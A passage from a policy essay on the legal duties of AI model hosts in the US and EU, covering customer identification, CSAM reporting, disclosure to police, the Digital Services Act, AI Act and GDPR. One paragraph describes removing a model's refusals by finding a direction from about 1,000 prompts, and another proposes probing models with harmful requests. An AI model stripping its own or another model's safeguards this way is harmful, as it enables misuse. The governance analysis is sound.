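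To comply, the data centre's operator must identify the ultimate owners of its large customers. The threshold is a combined processing performance of 12 million, in a unit that reflects both a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. This equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. But someone can run Kimi K3 on 20 processors, and a fraudster who only needs a model to write polite letters can use a single gaming card.

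### Bills about Chinese models

For much of 2026, politicians in Washington worried about where open-weight models come from. In a joint report with another committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese models and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees' chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American telephone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars.

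US proposals on Chinese AI models range from publicising their risks to restricting their use. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* reports that in July Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department for broader limits on government contractors' use of Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of these models.

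None of these three proposals, as described, would stop an American host from selling access to DeepSeek's models to private customers. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have gone further by banning imports of Chinese AI technology, which could have made downloading the models illegal. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire.

Hosts could comply with a disclosure rule fairly easily, because their billing records already show which model each customer uses. A ban on hosting would probably make misuse harder to detect. Many of DeepSeek's honest users would switch to an American model, but anyone who wanted to misuse DeepSeek could use a Chinese host or a private machine, where American investigators would find it much harder to get records.

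### Reporting child sexual abuse material

American law requires online services to report apparent CSAM once they actually know about it. Reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes them to the police. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sexual activity. A service that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 the first time, or $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. Services must also preserve the material they report for a year.

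The reporting duty applies to communication services and to companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network. A host processes its customers' text for a fee, so it very likely qualifies. But the duty will seldom arise for a host of text models, because the legal definition of child pornography covers pictures and video, and a written story would not normally require a report. An uploaded photograph or a request for help approaching a particular child could require one.

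The statute expressly does not require a service to monitor its users or search for this material. A host that scans carefully has to report what it finds, employ people to check it, and explain the numbers to journalists. Hosts have little to report if they never look, so the law gives them little incentive to scan, although many large companies do.

Congress has a constitutional reason to leave out a duty to search. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but not searches that a private company chooses to make. If Congress forced hosts to scan prompts for crime, a court might treat the hosts as government agents. A defendant could then argue that the host had searched his prompts without a warrant, and the judge might exclude the evidence, which could make a conviction harder to get.

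A law that gave hosts the same duty to search as banks could fail in court, even though the banks' duty has survived for decades. In 1976 the US Supreme Court held that customers have no constitutional expectation of privacy in the records their banks keep, but courts have given more protection to the contents of emails. Prompts are more like emails than cheques, since people write to models about their illnesses, marriages and employers.

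### What a host may tell the police

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally allows an American host to examine messages stored on its own service, but it restricts whom the host may tell about them. If an employee reads flagged prompts and sees that a customer is preparing to defraud a builder's suppliers, the act may prevent her from forwarding the prompts to the FBI.

A service open to the public may not normally disclose the contents of customers' communications without consent or a legal demand such as a warrant. However, it may send CSAM reports to the national centre, and it may tell the authorities what it knows if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. It may also disclose content to protect its own rights or property, which would probably cover a case where someone uses a stolen key to run up a large bill.

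The fraud against the suppliers fits none of these exceptions well. Another exception lets a service give the police evidence of a crime if it found the evidence inadvertently, but a host that runs a fraud classifier is looking for such evidence. The host could avoid the problem by getting its customers' consent in its terms of service, though a host that advertises privacy might not want to ask for it.

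The act has looser rules for metadata shared between companies. A host may give another private company a customer's account records, such as a name or network address, but it needs consent or an exception to volunteer them to the government. Hosts could therefore warn each other about a fraudster's account more freely than they could warn the police. However, Egan and Heim, whose proposal for identifying cloud customers depends partly on such exchanges, warn that antitrust law may restrict information-sharing between competitors. It is unclear whether a fingerprint of a prompt, like those that could have exposed LameHug, would count as content or as a record.

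Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act for email and rented computers, and how it applies to AI hosts is unsettled. Its protection for content held by a processing company depends on whether the company may access that content for any purpose other than storing or processing it. A host that reserves the right to use prompts to improve its products may therefore be freer to disclose them than one that promises not to use them that way.

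The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would remove some of this uncertainty. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need". The sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese organisations that rent chips they cannot buy. A similar provision for hosts would help those that already look for fraud and want to report it, but it would not make other hosts start looking.

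### Which customers must a host refuse?

American hosts must not serve people and organisations on the Treasury's sanctions lists, whatever they want to use the model for. The Treasury can fine a company that serves one by mistake, so hosts have good reason to check customers' names, but these checks can miss customers who give false ones.

No general federal law requires a host to close a fraudster's account. A host that knowingly helped with a particular crime could be prosecuted as an accomplice, but knowing that some customers are criminals does not amount to that. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided a terrorist attack by letting Islamic State use their services. The companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had no particular connection to the attack. A host that ignored a precise warning about one account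 would have a weaker defense.

### Does a host provide "hosting" in Europe?

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to most online intermediaries since February 2024, including foreign ones that offer their services in the EU. It forbids imposing a general duty on these companies to monitor what they transmit or store, or to search actively for illegal activity. But if a hosting service learns of something that makes it suspect that a crime involving a threat to a person's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen, it must promptly inform the police or courts in the country concerned. This duty would cover a planned school attack but not invoice fraud.

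The AI industry calls a company that sells access to a model a host, but such a company may not provide "hosting" under the act. The legal term means storing information that a customer has provided, at the customer's request, so whether a company qualifies depends largely on its product.

Civitai clearly provides hosting, because users upload models and pictures for it to keep. Fireworks probably does too when a customer uploads a customised model or uses its Response API to store conversations for 30 days. But a host that answers a prompt and then deletes it has stored nothing at the customer's request, and the answer comes from the model rather than the customer. Even keeping a safety log may not count as hosting, because the host keeps it for its own purposes. A router looks more like a "mere conduit", the act's term for a service that carries other people's information. The EU's highest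 court does not appear to have ruled on any of these questions.

A host's duty to report a threat to life could depend on whether it stores conversations. Suppose a host that stores nothing runs a classifier on each prompt, and the classifier detects a credible plan to kill someone. If the host does not legally count as a hosting service, the act does not require it to tell anybody, but a competitor that stored the same conversation for the customer would have to report it. The ban on general monitoring duties would not protect the first host's customers either, so an EU country could argue that it was free to require scanning.

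Where the act applies, it allows targeted measures. A company does not lose its protection from liability merely because it investigates misuse voluntarily and in good faith. Courts can also order a service to deal with particular illegal content. A court could probably order a host to block LameHug's two prompts, but probably not to look for all malware.

Hosting services must also usually give a customer reasons for suspending an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. This requirement is nearly the opposite of the secrecy around banks' reports. An honest security consultant can use the reasons to correct a mistake, but a fraudster can also use them to work out what to change next time.

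### What the AI Act asks of a company that runs someone else's model

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. DeepSeek is the provider of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. Developers of models that pose such a risk must assess and reduce it, protect the model, and report serious incidents.

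A host that runs the model unchanged does not take on these duties. The act's rules for importers and distributors do not apply either, because they cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, rather than bare models. If the host builds its own chatbot on DeepSeek's model, it becomes the provider of that chatbot and must, for example, make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. It still has no general duty to search users' conversations for crime.

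The developer must therefore reduce the risk of misuse on other companies' machines, even though it cannot see that misuse. The host can see the prompts but has no matching duty.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a host that modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning rarely comes close to that threshold, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of it.

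Suppose a developer trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ in this case, so the threshold would be a third of that, 8 × 10²³. Removing the model's refusals might involve running 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens through it to find the direction to delete. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 30 million times less than the threshold. A company that removes a model's refusals and sells access to it would probably not become its provider on this test, although it has changed the model's behaviour more than most fine-tuning does. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission could adopt a test based on what a change does instead of how much computing it takes.

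### Scanning under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts scanning by hosts more than either of these acts does. Prompts often contain personal data, such as names in a letter, symptoms in a medical question, or a customer list in a spreadsheet. When a business buys tokens, the host normally handles this data only on the business's instructions. If the host also scans prompts for its own safety purposes, it probably becomes legally responsible for that use and needs its own justification.

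The most likely justification is a "legitimate interest", and the regulation gives preventing fraud and protecting networks as examples. But the host must weigh its interest against the rights of the people in the data, use no more data than it needs, and delete the data once it is no longer needed. A classifier that reads each prompt in memory and keeps only a score is easier to defend than a 30-day log of everybody's prompts. Data about health, religion, sexuality and political opinions gets extra protection, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify processing it. A scanner that reads every prompt is bound to come across all of these kinds of data.

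The GDPR also limits what hosts can do after an alert. If software alone closes a freelance developer's account and he loses a week's income, he may be able to demand that a person review the decision. Sharing a list of suspected criminals would be harder still, because the GDPR allows private companies to process data about criminal offences only under official control or where a law specifically permits it. An American host could be breaking European law if it sends a rival the account details of a suspect who lives in Lyon, even if American law allows it.

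### The case for making hosts act

Lawyers sometimes argue that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. Supporters of new duties can say that this is often the host, because it can refuse a request before the model answers and spread the cost over many customers, while people who receive fraudulent emails have to be careful every time.

A legal duty would also remove the commercial disadvantage of being strict, because every host would have to make the same checks. Some hosts might welcome such a law because it would let them make checks they already want to make.

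This argument is persuasive when the host can recognise the misuse. Cancelling a stolen key after a warning, or blocking a prompt that investigators have found in malware, would take little effort and could protect many people. The argument is much weaker for a single letter about changed bank details, because the host cannot tell whether the sender is honest. The company that receives the letter can probably prevent the loss more easily by telephoning its supplier.

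### Identifying the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a stricter duty for a much smaller group. Cloud companies would identify any customer whose total use of computing power approached the amount needed to train a leading model. They would check who owned the customer, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

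The scheme has several strengths. In 2023 it would have affected only a handful of models, with training costs comparable to GPT-4's estimated $50 million, so a thorough check would have cost little by comparison. Cloud companies already track how many hours each customer uses their chips, so they could apply the threshold without reading anyone's code or data. The government could also cut off a dangerous customer at any time, which it cannot do once a chip has left the country.

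Egan and Heim did not design the scheme for hosts, and they explicitly left out the computing power used to run models. They accepted that it would miss smaller models that criminals already use, and thought a threshold low enough to catch everything would produce too much information to be useful.

The studio behind the fake dating profiles shows why it is hard to adapt. If each of the studio's 2.36 million messages took 2,200 tokens, it used about 5.2 billion tokens in two weeks, or 2.6 billion a week. OpenRouter handles 250 trillion a week, enough for about 96,000 customers of that size. A threshold low enough to catch the studio could therefore also catch tens of thousands of honest businesses. Customers could also split their work between accounts to stay below the threshold, as some bank customers do with cash deposits. Egan and Heim propose that companies share information about such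 customers, with privacy protections and clearer guidance on antitrust law.

### Checks on customers who use stripped models

The founder of Tech Against Terrorism, which tested how readily models help with terrorist requests, wants legal obligations to apply to open-weight models throughout the supply chain. He says hosts in particular are well placed to carry out proportionate checks on customers who run models stripped of their safeguards at scale. He particularly fears a stripped version of a leading model that anyone with an account could use from a country with permissive laws.

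A host could apply such a rule without reading ordinary customers' prompts. It knows which model each account uses, and relatively few customers need a model that refuses nothing. Of those who do, a security company could explain its work and show a contract with a client, and a novelist could at least give her name. The largest models need many processors, so a host would also notice anyone who wanted to run one privately on its machines.

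The host would first have to decide which models count as stripped. An uploader can give a model a bland title, and Fireworks would have thousands of customers' models to consider. A host could test each model by sending it 200 plainly harmful requests and limiting each answer to 500 tokens. This would generate at most 100,000 tokens per model, which would cost well under a dollar for most open-weight models. Any model that answered nearly all the requests would qualify for checks, whatever its title.

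The phrase "at scale" is a more serious weakness, because misuse can involve few tokens. A terrorist may need twenty answers, and a fraudster who sells a thousand phishing emails a day may use fewer tokens than a novelist with a long manuscript. Hosts could usefully identify companies that resell stripped models by their volume, but would learn little about those companies' users. Ordinary models also helped with terrorism fairly often when the user claimed to be a researcher, so some offenders would not need a stripped model.

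### Small hosts, foreign hosts and surveillance

The business groups that opposed Commerce's identification rule would probably raise similar objections to a duty for hosts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identification rules costly, especially burdensome for small businesses, and ineffective against large-scale abuse. It asked the government to revise or withdraw the 2021 order and encourage good security practice instead. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, called the rule overbroad, said it would not improve security, and wanted the department to promote anti-abuse programmes first. Both groups speak for companies that would have to pay, but some of their points are strong.

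The cost of identity checks would depend mostly on the number of free accounts. If a check cost $2, a host with 500,000 free accounts would spend $1 million on users who had paid it nothing. The host could delay the check until a customer bought something, but that could have missed LameHug, whose short prompts would have fitted within a free allowance. The Commerce Department's proposal would have covered free trials for this sort of reason. Hosts might respond to such a requirement by ending free access, which would hurt students and hobbyists more than criminals with stolen cards.

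Fixed compliance costs would hurt small hosts most. If compliance required one specialist, some software and a yearly audit, at a total cost of $300,000, that would be 0.03% of revenue for a host with $1 billion a year but 6% for a host with $5 million. A law could exempt small hosts, but criminals would then know which hosts to use. Shared tools, like those Commerce wanted its consortium to provide, seem better than an exemption. Commerce also proposed letting companies that resell another firm's cloud services adopt that firm's identification programme.

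Foreign hosts are harder to regulate. Some companies told Commerce that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds, and a buyer of tokens can move far more easily than a company with its databases on Amazon's machines. The government could reach some foreign hosts by requiring American routers to use only hosts that met the standard, but a fraudster could still open an account directly with a host abroad.

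Identifying customers would also make hosted models more intrusive, even if nobody scanned prompts. A host may now hold someone's questions about a divorce but know her only by an email address. If it also had her passport, a thief who copied its records could link the questions to her, and Dragos has shown that thieves do get into hosts' systems. The host could reduce this danger by having a separate company check the passport and confirm only that the customer is a real person who is not on a sanctions list. Police who had evidence against an account could then use a warrant to get the name from that company, though it would be the wrong person's name if the account's key had been stolen.
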